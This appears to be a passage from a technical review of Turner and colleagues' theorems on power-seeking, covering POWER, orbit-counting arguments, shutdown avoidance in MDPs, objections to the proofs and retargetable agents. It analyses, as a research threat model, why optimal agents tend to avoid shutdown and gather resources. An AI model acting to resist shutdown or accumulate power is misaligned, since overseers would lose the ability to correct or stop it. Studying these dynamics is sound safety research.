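Amodei and colleagues had considered empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of control, for a similar purpose. Turner and colleagues objected that someone has to choose how many steps ahead empowerment looks, and that in some environments the result alternates depending on whether that number is odd or even. POWER avoids this extra choice by using the agent's own discount rate.

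### Candy, chocolate or a hug

Turner's standard example is an agent that can eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend, and then stays with its choice forever. Each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1. With only one outcome available, the agent averages a reward of 1/2 per step. With three, it picks the best and averages 3/4. With n options, the average is n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

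Suppose the agent must first choose between taking the candy and waiting, and that waiting lets it choose between chocolate and the hug on the next step. The wait state has its own random reward. Its POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate, because it leads to two options, while the POWER of the candy state is 1/2. At the start, an agent that gives little weight to future rewards compares only the rewards for candy and for waiting, so its POWER is close to 2/3. An agent that gives them a lot of weight is effectively choosing among all three outcomes, so its POWER is close to 3/4. For discount rates γ in between, POWER at the start is 2/3 + γ²/12.

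The definition can also be used to work out the share of goals for which each choice is best. Candy gives reward c on every step. Waiting gives reward w once and then m, the better of the other two rewards, on every later step, for a discounted average of (1 − γ)w + γm. Since c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that waiting is at least as good as candy equals the average of that expression over all goals. The average of w is 1/2 and the average of m is 2/3, so the chance is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or (3 + γ)/6. It rises from 1/2 when γ is 0 to 2/3 when γ is 1. A very far-sighted agent should wait unless candy is the best of the three outcomes, which is true for one goal in three.

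In this terminology, an action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Turner therefore treats power-seeking as a matter of degree that can change from step to step. For example, a clown who steals millions from gangsters gains power, then loses it by burning the money. Optimal agents mostly acquire power to use it and do not hoard it for ever, as when the agent that waits finally settles on the chocolate.

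The comparison can also depend on the agent's time horizon. Suppose one door opens onto two rooms and another onto a corridor that leads to three, and the agent stays permanently in whichever room it picks. The first door gives a POWER of 2/3. The second gives 1/2 + γ/4, which is lower for short-sighted agents but higher once γ exceeds 2/3.

One property of POWER helps answer Turner's original question about random goals. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can step from one state to another and straight back, the two states differ in POWER by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 0.01. A similar bound holds for each individual goal. So whatever the goal, a far-sighted agent's abilities hardly change when it takes a step it can quickly undo. Only a step it can't quickly undo, such as pushing a crate into a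 corner, can change them much, and measuring the agent's ability to achieve a handful of random goals has a fair chance of revealing that change.

### POWER in gridworlds

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, later calculated POWER in larger environments. He generated random reward functions for a grid by drawing each cell's reward uniformly between 0 and 1. He computed the optimal policy for each reward function and averaged the results for every cell. In a three-by-three grid, POWER was higher in the centre than in the corners. An agent in the centre can reach any cell within two steps, while getting from one corner to the opposite corner takes four.

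In a maze, the pattern depended on the discount rate. With γ at 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at every junction. The n/(n + 1) rule explains this, since an agent this short-sighted cares only about where it can be on the next step. It has two options at a dead end (stay or go back), three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction, which give POWER of about 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. With γ at 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze, from which no other cell was far away. Harris found the same shift in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

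Harris thought this hinted at conflict, because far-sighted agents with different goals may end up competing for the few places they all value. He then simulated a human and a dominant AI sharing a grid, and reported that agents whose final goals did not compete still tended, on average, to compete over the states that were useful to them. He called this direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. The evidence is about agents with random goals and perfect plans in small grids. No agent in the single-agent experiments had to learn its behaviour by trial and error.

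Competition matters because the conjecture is about harm to others, while POWER was first defined for a single agent. On AXRP, Turner described work by Jacob Stavrianos, which he had supervised, on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. If two people play chess badly, each has the power to win, because perfect play could beat the other's actual moves. Their combined power therefore exceeds the one win available. This surplus shrinks as both players improve, and it disappears once neither could do better against the other's play.

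Filan pointed out that in much of life, unlike in chess, one person can gain power without taking it from others. Someone who invents the computer and sells copies, for example, gives other people new abilities as well. Turner had no formal result for such cases. He expected an AI's easiest ways of gaining power to involve taking it from people, because power is useful for almost everything and people already compete hard for it. This is an argument about economics and politics, and the mathematics of POWER neither supports nor undermines it.

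### Doubts about the definition

Averaging over goals requires deciding how likely each goal is. After Turner's 2020 talk, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that power seemed to appear only for particular choices of distribution. If the distribution contained mostly strange goals that favour being unable to act, the average would favour shutdown. Turner replied that in a system with finitely many states, one can draw every state's reward from the same distribution, which treats all states alike and requires no view about which goals are reasonable. He acknowledged that the neutral choice was less clear for the infinitely many utility functions an agent might have. In later versions of their paper, he and his colleagues relied less on the choice of distribution by counting the ways of reassigning rewards to states.

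Another problem is that optimal value assumes the agent always finds the best plan. Turner imagined a person facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. There may be some bizarre series of twitches that would incapacitate them all, so the person's average optimal value is still high, although anyone would call the person powerless. Robert Miles, another participant, asked how an agent confined to a box could gain power by escaping if it already had a good plan for getting out. Turner agreed that this was a big issue. An agent that foresees its own success already has the power, and its power would change only when something surprised it.

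His preferred solution was to replace the best possible plan with the plan that a particular agent would find. Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent choosing between two states. The first leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The second leads to three, but two of them can each be reached only by one exact action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the second state has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that can't find the two hidden outcomes would get 1/2 in the second state and 2/3 in the first, so in practice the first gives it more control. The theorems about optimal policies use the original definition, so they apply to an agent that would find both hidden outcomes.

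Readers of Harris's posts raised other cases where more options do not seem to mean more power. A car buyer who publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000 gives up options and gets a better price. A machine that is superhumanly good at making paperclips and useless at everything else would have a low average score across goals, but most people would still call it powerful. "Power" has more than one everyday sense, and POWER measures only the ability to do many different things.

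### When more POWER is not optimal

Choices that lead to more POWER are not always optimal for most goals, so the theory needs more than one theorem. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Using a step to upgrade this ability would add the missing spot and so increase the person's power, but for nearly every destination it is better to go there at once. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* describes a small environment with the same feature. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of goals.

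In an earlier counterexample, which involves no detour, an agent at a crossroads can go to a glade and stay there forever, or go to an oasis, then a rock, and then either the mountains or a house, where it stays. The chance that a state's reward is below x is x², so high rewards are more common than low ones. The discount rate is 0.12, so the agent gives little weight to future rewards. The glade offers no further choice, so its POWER is the average reward, 0.667. The oasis leads to a later choice and has a higher POWER, about 0.683, but the glade is the better option for most goals.

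Turner and colleagues gave the share as about 91%, but this appears to be an error, because their own formula gives about 51%. The glade is optimal when its reward is at least 0.88 times the reward of the oasis plus 0.1056 times that of the rock plus 0.0144 times the better of the last two. If that sum is y, the chance that the glade is optimal is 1 − y², and y² averages about 0.491. The counterexample still works, since any share above half is enough, but the margin is much smaller than the published 91% would give.

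The result comes from the difference between a mean and a median. POWER is a mean, while the share of goals that favour an action depends on how often that action has the higher value. A single draw from this skewed distribution has a mean of 0.67 and a median of 0.71. Going to the oasis gives a weighted average of several draws, which has a median closer to its mean. Slightly more goals therefore favour the glade, although those that favour the oasis do so by a larger margin.

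After this, Turner and colleagues could not claim that optimal policies seek power in every environment. An early version of their paper also proved that an environment's layout does not always determine which action is optimal for more goals, because the answer can change with the distribution of rewards. They had to find conditions on the layout, and sometimes on the discount rate, under which optimal policies do seek power. Turner compared the problem to travelling to a random place on Earth. Driving to the nearest airport is a good first step for most destinations, but not for someone with a private jet that can take off from anywhere.

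This part of the work attracted Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, who spent a month reading the power paper and *Reframing Impact* and discussing them with Turner. In *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, Shimi wrote that he had thought of impact measures as Turner's main work, but found power-seeking "more exciting". He admired how Turner had reduced a question about countless goals to one about symmetries in the environment. He still valued AUP for clarifying the idea of impact, though he got less out of rereading the series and considered it less relevant to his own research.

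## The 2021 theorem: what is proved about optimal policies

The symmetries that Shimi admired are the basis of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner and colleagues published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Turner, Smith and colleagues wrote the first draft, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019), in reply to the sceptics Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, who had argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. Turner and colleagues wanted to show that an agent with no instincts can still have a reason to avoid shutdown, and that this reason comes from how the states of its environment connect.

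### Futures as lists of visits

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads through a hall to room 1. The right branch leads through a different hall to either room 2 or room 3. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there forever.

A discounted visit distribution lists how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with a visit n steps away counting as γⁿ. If γ is 0.9 and the agent goes left, the list has 1 for the fork, 0.9 for the left hall, 8.1 for room 1 (0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + …) and 0 for every other state. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

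To find what a future is worth for a given goal, multiply each entry by the reward of its state and add up the results. Attainable utility is the largest total available:

V*(s, γ) = max Σ f(x) · R(x), over all f in F(s)

F(s) is the set of visit distributions the agent can produce from state s, and the sum covers every state x. The formula separates the layout of the environment, which determines F, from the goal, R, so one can hold the environment fixed and ask what changes as the goal varies.

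A set of futures contains a copy of a smaller set if some relabelling of the states turns every future in the smaller set into one in the larger. At the fork, swapping the two halls and swapping room 1 with room 2 turns "left hall, then room 1" into "right hall, then room 2", which is one of the two futures on the right. The right branch therefore contains a copy of the left branch, plus a future that ends in room 3. The match has to be exact, including the timing. If the right branch had a second hall before its rooms, its futures would spread their visits over more states than the left branch's future does, and no relabelling would make them match.

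Only futures that could be strictly the best for some goal need a copy. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two rooms could also alternate between them forever, but alternating would never do better than staying in the room with the higher reward, so that future needs no copy.

### Counting relabelled goals

In one example, an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and then settle in one of two other final states, A and B. The agent is so far-sighted that only the reward of its final state matters. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, which gives six possible goals.

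| Shutdown | A | B | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stay on, settle in B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | stay on, settle in A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stay on, settle in B |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | stay on, settle in A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | shutdown |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | shutdown |

Staying on is optimal in four of the six assignments. With n other final states and rewards that all differ, shutdown has the highest reward in 1/(n + 1) of the assignments, so staying on is optimal in the other n/(n + 1). Turner and colleagues gave an example with n = 10 in the 2019 draft. In a small grid from a standard AI textbook, the agent could settle in any of eleven states, one of which represented shutdown. They calculated that avoiding shutdown was optimal for 10/11 of reward functions.

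The six goals in the table make up an orbit, the set of all reward functions made by reshuffling one reward function's rewards among the states. (Strictly, the orbit also includes reshufflings of the rewards for states the agent only passes through, but those make no difference here.) A probability distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, made by reshuffling the states in the same way. A single reward function is the special case where the distribution gives that function probability 1.

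Turner and colleagues defined "most" by counting within orbits. If f₁ and f₂ are two quantities that depend on the goal, such as the POWER of two states, then

f₁ ≥most f₂ means that, in every orbit, at least as many members have f₁ > f₂ as have f₁ < f₂.

They compared this to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one ballot. Ties count for neither side, so the relation can hold even when one option is strictly better under only a few goals. If the three final states have rewards of 3, 3 and 1, there are three distinct ways to assign them. Staying on is strictly better when shutdown has the reward of 1. In the other two assignments, shutdown and one of the alternatives both have a reward of 3, so the agent can do equally well by shutting down or staying on. If every state has the same reward, the orbit has only one member, which is a tie.

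It is also not safe to chain these comparisons. One state may have more POWER than a second for most distributions, and the second more than a third for most distributions, but the two comparisons need not hold for the same distributions. An agent facing a series of choices might therefore keep its options open at any given choice for at least half of the distributions in an orbit, but at all of the choices for much less than half.

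### More options at every discount rate

The first main result concerns states. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for every discount rate γ from 0 to 1

POWER(s′, γ) ≤most POWER(s, γ)

A state that offers the same options as another, and possibly more, has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. In this sense, the right hall has at least as much POWER as the left hall, whether the agent is short-sighted or far-sighted.

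The second concerns actions. Suppose an agent in state s can take action a or action a′, the futures after a contain a copy of the futures after a′, and the agent can reach the states beyond each action only by taking that action. The relabelling must also leave all other states alone. Write P(a, γ) for the probability that a is optimal in s when the reward function comes from a given distribution. Then

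P(a′, γ) ≤most P(a, γ)

and the states that a leads to also have, on average, at least as much POWER for most distributions. At the fork, going right is therefore optimal at least as often as going left. This is the sense in which keeping options open "tends to be" optimal.

The proof pairs each reward function that favours going left with one that favours going right. Given a reward function for which left is strictly better, it exchanges the rewards of the two halls and the rewards of rooms 1 and 2. The future that ends in room 2 is now worth what the left branch was worth before, and the left branch is worth what that future was worth before, which was less. Going right is therefore strictly better after the swap. Repeating the swap restores the original reward function, so no two left-favouring reward functions turn into the same right-favouring one. Each left-favouring reward function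 therefore has its own right-favouring partner in the same orbit, so the left-favouring ones can't outnumber the right-favouring ones in any orbit.

This argument doesn't use Room 3, which can only add to the goals for which going right is optimal. Turner and colleagues proved that an extra option of this kind makes the inequality strict for any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

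In the table, swapping shutdown's reward with A's turns the last two rows into rows two and four, and swapping it with B's turns them into rows three and one. The two swaps never produce the same row, so each goal that favours shutdown is matched by two that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues left open whether a million such swaps would always imply a stronger incentive than one. For simple final states like these, more swaps do imply a stronger incentive, which is why the fraction is n/(n + 1).

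They also applied the result to the problem that started this line of research. Since a robot has strictly fewer options after breaking a vase, they suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it. This is weaker than it sounds, because an optimal policy can leave the vase whole at first and break it later. Suppose the robot can stand in ten places, with the vase either whole or broken, which makes twenty states, and can settle in any of them. It cares only about the reward of the state where it settles, and every state has a different reward. Leaving the vase whole at first is optimal however the rewards are assigned, because the robot can still break it later. But the vase is broken in ten of the twenty states, so the best state has a broken vase in half of all possible assignments, and in those the optimal policy eventually breaks it.

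### When only the long run counts

Exact copies are rare. The earlier choice between taking the candy and waiting for chocolate or a hug does not meet this condition. After taking the candy, the agent spends all its remaining time in one state, while waiting always makes it visit another state once first, so no relabelling of states can turn one pattern into the other.

This affects the result as well as the proof. When rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, waiting is optimal for 58% of goals at γ = 0.5. But suppose the four states after the start have rewards of 0, 97, 99 and 100 in some order. Taking the candy is worth the candy's reward on every step, and waiting is worth the average of the wait state's reward and the better of the last two. If the candy's reward is 100, taking it is always optimal. If it is 99, taking it is still optimal, because waiting is worth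 at most (97 + 100)/2, or 98.5. If it is 97, waiting is optimal unless the wait state's reward is 0. If the candy's reward is 0, waiting is always optimal. Waiting is therefore optimal in 10 of the 24 assignments and taking the candy in 14. Taking the candy is also optimal more often if the start state is included in the permutations, with a fifth reward of 0. So waiting has more POWER under uniform rewards, but it is optimal for only a minority of the reward functions in this orbit.

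Waiting is optimal more often for a more patient agent. It is optimal in a majority of the 24 assignments only once γ passes 0.97, and in 16 of them, the expected two-thirds, once γ is above 0.99. With other rewards, the threshold for a majority could be higher still.

To cover layouts like this one, Turner and colleagues turned to agents that maximise their average reward per step, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. Rewards on the way then make no difference, and a future reduces to the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. An agent that settles in one state spends all its time there, and an agent that goes back and forth between two spends half its time in each. Let D and D′ be two sets of these long-run patterns, all reachable from the current state. If D contains a copy of D′, and neither set shares any states with the other patterns that could be strictly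 best, then

P(D′, 1) ≤most P(D, 1)

where P(D, 1) is the probability that an optimal policy ends up in one of the patterns in D. Put simply, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. The two sets no longer need matching routes, so the candy example qualifies. The candy is a single final state, and waiting leads to two.

A corollary applies to any single state in which the agent could remain for ever. As long as the agent could choose at least one other such state, policies that maximise average reward end up elsewhere at least as often as they end up there. On its own, this has little to do with danger, because the agent can still pass through the state. A robot that could idle in the middle of a room will usually have somewhere better to idle, but it may well cross the middle of the room on its way. The agent can't leave shutdown, however, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether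 to end up elsewhere, and optimal policies therefore tend to do so.

Turner and colleagues illustrated the corollary with the game Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies by going left but could reach thousands of other final states by going any other way. They kept the game's rules but replaced its usual score with arbitrary reward functions. Most of these still make it optimal not to go left. The 2019 draft had drawn a similar conclusion about noughts and crosses, where most goals make it optimal to keep the game going as long as possible.

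The draft also considered an agent that will go into shutdown unless it does something to prevent it. Avoiding shutdown was still optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, "no matter how complex the preventative action", because a finite number of steps does not change the long-run average reward. With a discount rate below 1, however, the delay makes later rewards worth less. Suppose the agent in the table's example must spend 50 steps without reward before it can settle in A or B. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 3 after this delay is worth as much as a reward of 1.8 from the start. The agent then prevents shutdown only if shutdown has a reward of 1, which is true of two of the six goals. If prevention takes 110 steps, it is optimal for none of them. An agent that discounts at all may therefore accept shutdown when resisting is slow enough, even if the corollary holds for the same agent without discounting.

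An optimal policy can also end up in a larger set of states without taking the action with more POWER at each step. In a 2021 online discussion of the paper, a reader gave the example of a car on a one-way street. Suppose the car can park for good in any of four bays, and the last bay stands for shutdown. A car in the first bay has the most options as long as it stays there. But the best bay is further on in three-quarters of assignments, so for most goals it is optimal to drive on and give up an option. The shutdown corollary still holds, because the last bay is best in only a quarter of assignments. POWER and optimality differ here because the car can also reach the later bays by waiting first. The conclusion that an action both leads to more POWER and is optimal for most goals requires the two actions to lead to separate sets of final states. Shutdown satisfies this condition automatically,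 since an agent in shutdown can't reach any other state.

### From the 2019 draft to the published paper

The first draft covered a much narrower range of cases. It dealt only with environments where each action has only one possible outcome, and it assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. Its main results about which actions were optimal applied only to agents that cared about nothing beyond the next step and to agents with γ approaching 1. Turner and colleagues conceded that without that assumption about rewards they "could not prove much of interest", because someone could tailor a distribution to favour any part of the environment.

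Counting by orbits let them drop that assumption. One can still tailor a distribution so that shutdown is almost always optimal, but reshuffling its states yields at least as many others for which avoiding shutdown is optimal at least as often as shutting down. Independent, identically distributed rewards became a special case. When every state's reward comes from the same distribution, reshuffling the states changes nothing, so the orbit has one member and the inequality holds for it. The published paper also allowed actions with random outcomes and, where exact copies exist, every discount rate.

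The general theorem of 2021 has a wider scope than the 2019 theorem but a weaker conclusion. Under the 2019 theorem, if one set of final states is more than K times the size of another, optimal policies are more than K times as likely to end up in the larger set. The 2021 theorem gives no such ratio, only a majority within each orbit.

Turner and colleagues also changed how they worded the claim. An intermediate draft from 2021 claimed that for most prior beliefs about an agent's reward function, one should expect its optimal policies to seek power. The published abstract instead states that "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power" in these environments. This is closer to what they proved, which is a count of reward functions and of distributions over them. A person's actual beliefs about what an AI system will want form a single distribution, and the theorem doesn't guarantee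 that this distribution is among the majority for which optimal policies tend to seek power.

The claim about shutdown also became more cautious. In 2019, Turner and colleagues argued that most goals would favour avoiding shutdown in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state. In 2021, they claimed this only for many such situations.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem applies to finite MDPs, in which the environment has a finite number of states and the agent always knows which one it is in. It therefore does not cover a household robot that sees only what is in front of its camera. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over to agents with partial information, but had not proved it.

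Another assumption is that the agent's policy is optimal, whatever its reward function. But Turner and colleagues write that "learned policies are rarely optimal".

The environment must also have the required symmetry. Turner and his coauthors acknowledged that a randomly generated MDP probably would not, but thought that more structured environments often would, such as games, rooms with breakable objects and anything with a shutdown state. The reader who proposed the one-way street objected that the paper never described this class of environments in simple terms or explained why it was the right one to study. Turner agreed that the conditions needed a clearer explanation, but found that they applied to almost every environment he wanted to reason about.

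Chance makes the symmetry much harder to find. The same reader imagined a version of Pac-Man in which one ghost moves at random. Going left still leads to one certain ending, but no other policy does, because the final state includes the ghost's position. No gamble is an exact copy of a certain outcome, so the corollary no longer applies. Chance could also change which choice is optimal more often. Suppose that going left and dying at once leads to ending X, while playing on leads to Y or Z on the toss of a coin. If the endings have rewards of 0, 9 and 10 in some order, X is best whenever it has the 9 or the 10, since the gamble is then worth at most 5. Dying at once is therefore optimal in four of the six assignments even though playing on leads to more final states, so counting final states is no longer enough to tell which choice is optimal more often. The player in this example has no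 choices after deciding to play on, and with enough of them, playing on would probably be optimal more often again.

Even in environments that meet every condition, the count includes goals that nobody would give a machine. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so they do not choose from the orbit at random. They replied that it may be hard to specify a member of the orbit that does not reward harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but it is a claim about designers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

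"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" goes beyond the mathematics in its discussion. It says that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, and it conjectures that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. But it also warns that its results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

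### The action log

The most probing objection came from the reader who had proposed the random ghost, and was about what counts as a state. Any environment's state can be expanded to include a log of every action the agent has taken so far, without affecting anything else. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, because their logs differ. The layout becomes a tree that branches in the same way at every point. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, every state in the tree has equal POWER. No action keeps more options open than any other, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

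A two-step example shows how. The agent first chooses left, which shuts it down, or right, which keeps it on. It then chooses left or right again, which leads to A or B if it is on and has no effect if it is shut down. Without the log, there are three final states, and staying on is optimal for two-thirds of goals, as in the table. With the log, there are four, because "shutdown after left, left" and "shutdown after left, right" are now different states. If the four states have four different rewards, the highest falls on a shutdown state in exactly half of the possible assignments, so staying on no longer has an advantage, even though only the log has changed.

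The reader concluded that something was wrong with the theory. If instrumental convergence is a real feature of a complicated environment, adding a passive log should not remove it. The problem might also arise without an added log. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the present is enough to work out everything the agent has done, so a sufficiently detailed state might already contain the log.

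Turner agreed that every state in the tree has equal POWER, but denied that this was a problem. The original goals still exist in the enlarged environment as the goals that ignore the log. For them, the two shutdown states always have the same reward, so staying on is optimal for two-thirds of them, as before. But they are now a tiny minority of the possible goals. A goal that can depend on the log can reward any sequence of actions, such as twitching forever or always choosing the action that comes first in the alphabet. Among all goals of that kind, no action has an advantage, and Turner thought it correct that instrumental convergence should vanish for them. He still expected instrumental convergence in practice, because people give machines much more structured goals.

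He also doubted that ordinary records work like the imagined log. Once an agent is destroyed, it can't affect what happens and a security camera stops recording its choices, but the imagined log goes on recording them even when they have no other effect. The reader replied that one could imagine an agent cut off from everything except a tiny part of the world that still registered its choices, and that this part should hardly affect what most goals favour.

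Turner was right about the mathematics. Under the theorem, an action has an advantage only where it leads to more options than another, and every branch of the tree offers the same options. But his defence depends on an assumption from outside the theorem. "Most reward functions" means most of those possible for a particular list of states, and someone has to choose the list. The theorem gives different answers for a coarse description in which all shutdowns are the same and a finer description of the same world. Turner preferred the coarse one, which assumes that real goals ignore the details it leaves out. That is a reasonable guess about many goals, but it has to be based on knowledge of how people choose goals or how training produces them.

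The reader suggested replacing the count with a weighting by how likely each goal is to appear in a real AI system, so that goals with short descriptions would count for more. Few short descriptions refer to a long history of actions, so the log would matter less. Turner pointed out that the definition of POWER could include such a weighting, but he was not convinced that it would have the intended effect, since some simple goals do depend on past actions. The orbit result cannot settle this, because a weighting towards simple goals is only one distribution. The theorem covers it only together with all its reshuffled versions, most of which give high weight to goals that are not simple.

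## Dropping the assumption of optimality: retargetable and trained agents

Turner and colleagues modelled highly intelligent agents as optimal policies and left learned policies to future work. A year later, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument doesn't require optimality. Even an agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility avoids shutdown for just as large a share of goals as an optimal agent does, because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative. The argument only requires that changing an agent's goal can change its choice, a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability.

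### What retargetability means

Suppose a robot can shut down for good or settle in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. Let A be the set that contains only shutdown, and B the set of the three other outcomes. A decision procedure takes a parameter θ, such as a list of utilities for the four outcomes, and p(A | θ) is the probability that it ends up with an outcome in A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ of the parameter's entries such that, for every θ,

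if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

Whenever the robot is more likely to shut down than to stay on, the rearrangement reverses this. For a robot that maximises utility, swapping shutdown's utility with that of the kitchen, the hall or the garden has this effect, so this robot has three such swaps.

A procedure is n-retargetable if there are n swaps that each turn any parameter favouring A over B into an allowed parameter favouring B over A, and two different swaps never produce the same parameter. Turner and Tadepalli proved that in every orbit of such a procedure, at least n times as many parameters favour B over A as favour A over B. The proof repeats the 2021 pairing argument once for each swap, so every parameter that favours A gets n partners of its own that favour B. This argument does not depend on how the procedure reaches its choice.

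The last condition is easy to overlook. Turner and Tadepalli constructed a case with six parameters, three of which favour A. Two swaps each turn those three into parameters that favour the alternative, but both swaps produce the same three, so the split is three to three rather than two to one.

The theorem shows that more swaps always mean a stronger tendency when the third condition holds, which settles a question left open in 2021. It also restores a ratio to the result about optimal policies, which had guaranteed only a majority. Turner and Tadepalli suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. The theorem covers only whole-number ratios, but they conjectured, without proving it, that three outcomes against two would give a ratio of 3/2.

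### Satisficers and noisy choosers

Assigning the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the robot's four outcomes in every possible order gives 24 possible goals. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose utility meets a threshold. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. For each decision procedure, the table counts the goals under which the robot is more likely to stay on and those under which it is more likely to shut down.

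| Procedure | Staying on likelier | Equally likely | Shutdown likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Lowest utility | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Satisficer, threshold 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 1 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 2 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Random outcome | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shuts down | 0 | 0 | 24 |

With a threshold of 2, two outcomes are good enough. If shutdown is one of them, the satisficer shuts down with probability 0.5. Otherwise, it stays on. When shutdown has the highest utility, the noisy chooser shuts down with probability 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.46 at temperature 2. At temperature 2, it is therefore more likely to stay on than shut down, whatever its goal.

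Averaged over all 24 goals, the robot shuts down a quarter of the time in every row but the last. Three of the four outcomes involve staying on, and all four come up equally often because these procedures depend only on the outcomes' utilities, even when they try less hard to maximise.

The satisficer also shows how weak "most" can be. In their three-outcome example, Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the goals strictly favour staying alive under each of four procedures. But by their figures, only a third do so for the satisficer, and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds because ties count for neither side.

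The robot that always shuts down ignores its parameter, so no swap can change what it does, and the theorem doesn't apply. The robot that picks a random outcome also ignores its parameter, but it counts as retargetable because the definition requires a reversal only when shutdown is the likelier result, which it never is for this robot. So the formal definition includes some procedures that nobody could redirect. A procedure falls outside the theorem only if it has a bias towards the smaller set that persists when its parameter changes. A system trained to imitate cautious people might have such a bias.

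### The procedures covered

Turner and Tadepalli proved the result for seven procedures:

- choosing an option with the highest expected utility;
- choosing at random among the options that tie for the highest;
- choosing an option with the lowest expected utility;
- Boltzmann-rational choice;
- drawing a fixed number of options at random and taking the best;
- satisficing;
- quantilising, which means choosing at random from the top share of options, such as the best tenth.

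They then proved it for any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, including odd procedures such as always taking the option with expected utility closest to 7.

The list includes quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. But the proof covers only quantilisers that start from a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely before the ranking. Much of the design's appeal comes from starting instead with a distribution that favours ordinary behaviour.

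The environment must still have the right symmetry. B has to contain n copies of A, and the swaps must leave the full set of options unchanged. A game in which staying alive leads only to gambles, while dying leads to a certain outcome, fails this test for both satisficers and maximisers. The theorem doesn't assume a finite environment or an agent that sees everything, but Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply it to an environment with infinitely many states that the agent only partly observes.

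### Montezuma's Revenge

All these procedures choose directly among outcomes, whereas a trained agent must learn how to reach them. To get closer to learning, Turner and Tadepalli analysed whether agents would tend to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The analysis was theoretical, and they trained no agents for it.

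They began with the player's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. They compared "down" with the other four and proved that a simple learner is 4-retargetable. The learner tries moves for 100 trials, exploring at random with probability ε, and then sticks with the move that seemed best. Its chance of finding the best move is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100, which they treat as close to 1. That is reasonable if ε is 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.92, but the bound is only 0.22 if ε is 0.01, so the proof needs a fair amount of exploration. This is the paper's only proof about learning by trial and error, and it covers a single move with a fixed reward.

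A tendency over moves can even work against survival. Suppose every first move except "down" kills the player. For most parameters, a procedure that is retargetable over moves will choose one of the other four and die. But a procedure that is retargetable over final outcomes will usually go down, because most outcomes require the player to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli compared this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination, where only the second takes skill. They considered retargetability over moves less worrying and less useful.

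The next proof assumes an agent that is rewarded for the screen it sees at step 1,000 and always reaches the screen with the highest reward. If the screens that require leaving the first room outnumber the others by n to 1, at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. Turner and Tadepalli did not count the screens, but they argued that leaving makes far more combinations of score, inventory and location possible, which is hard to doubt. The bigger assumption is that the agent can find the best screen, which would take an exhaustive search through 1,000 moves. Most of the reward functions would also look like random noise to a person.

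They therefore repeated the proof, again for a perfect maximiser, with a reward that a designer might actually write. It has one weight each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with a sword, a torch or an amulet instead. The key's weight can be swapped with each of the other three, so at least three times as many weightings favour leaving as favour staying.

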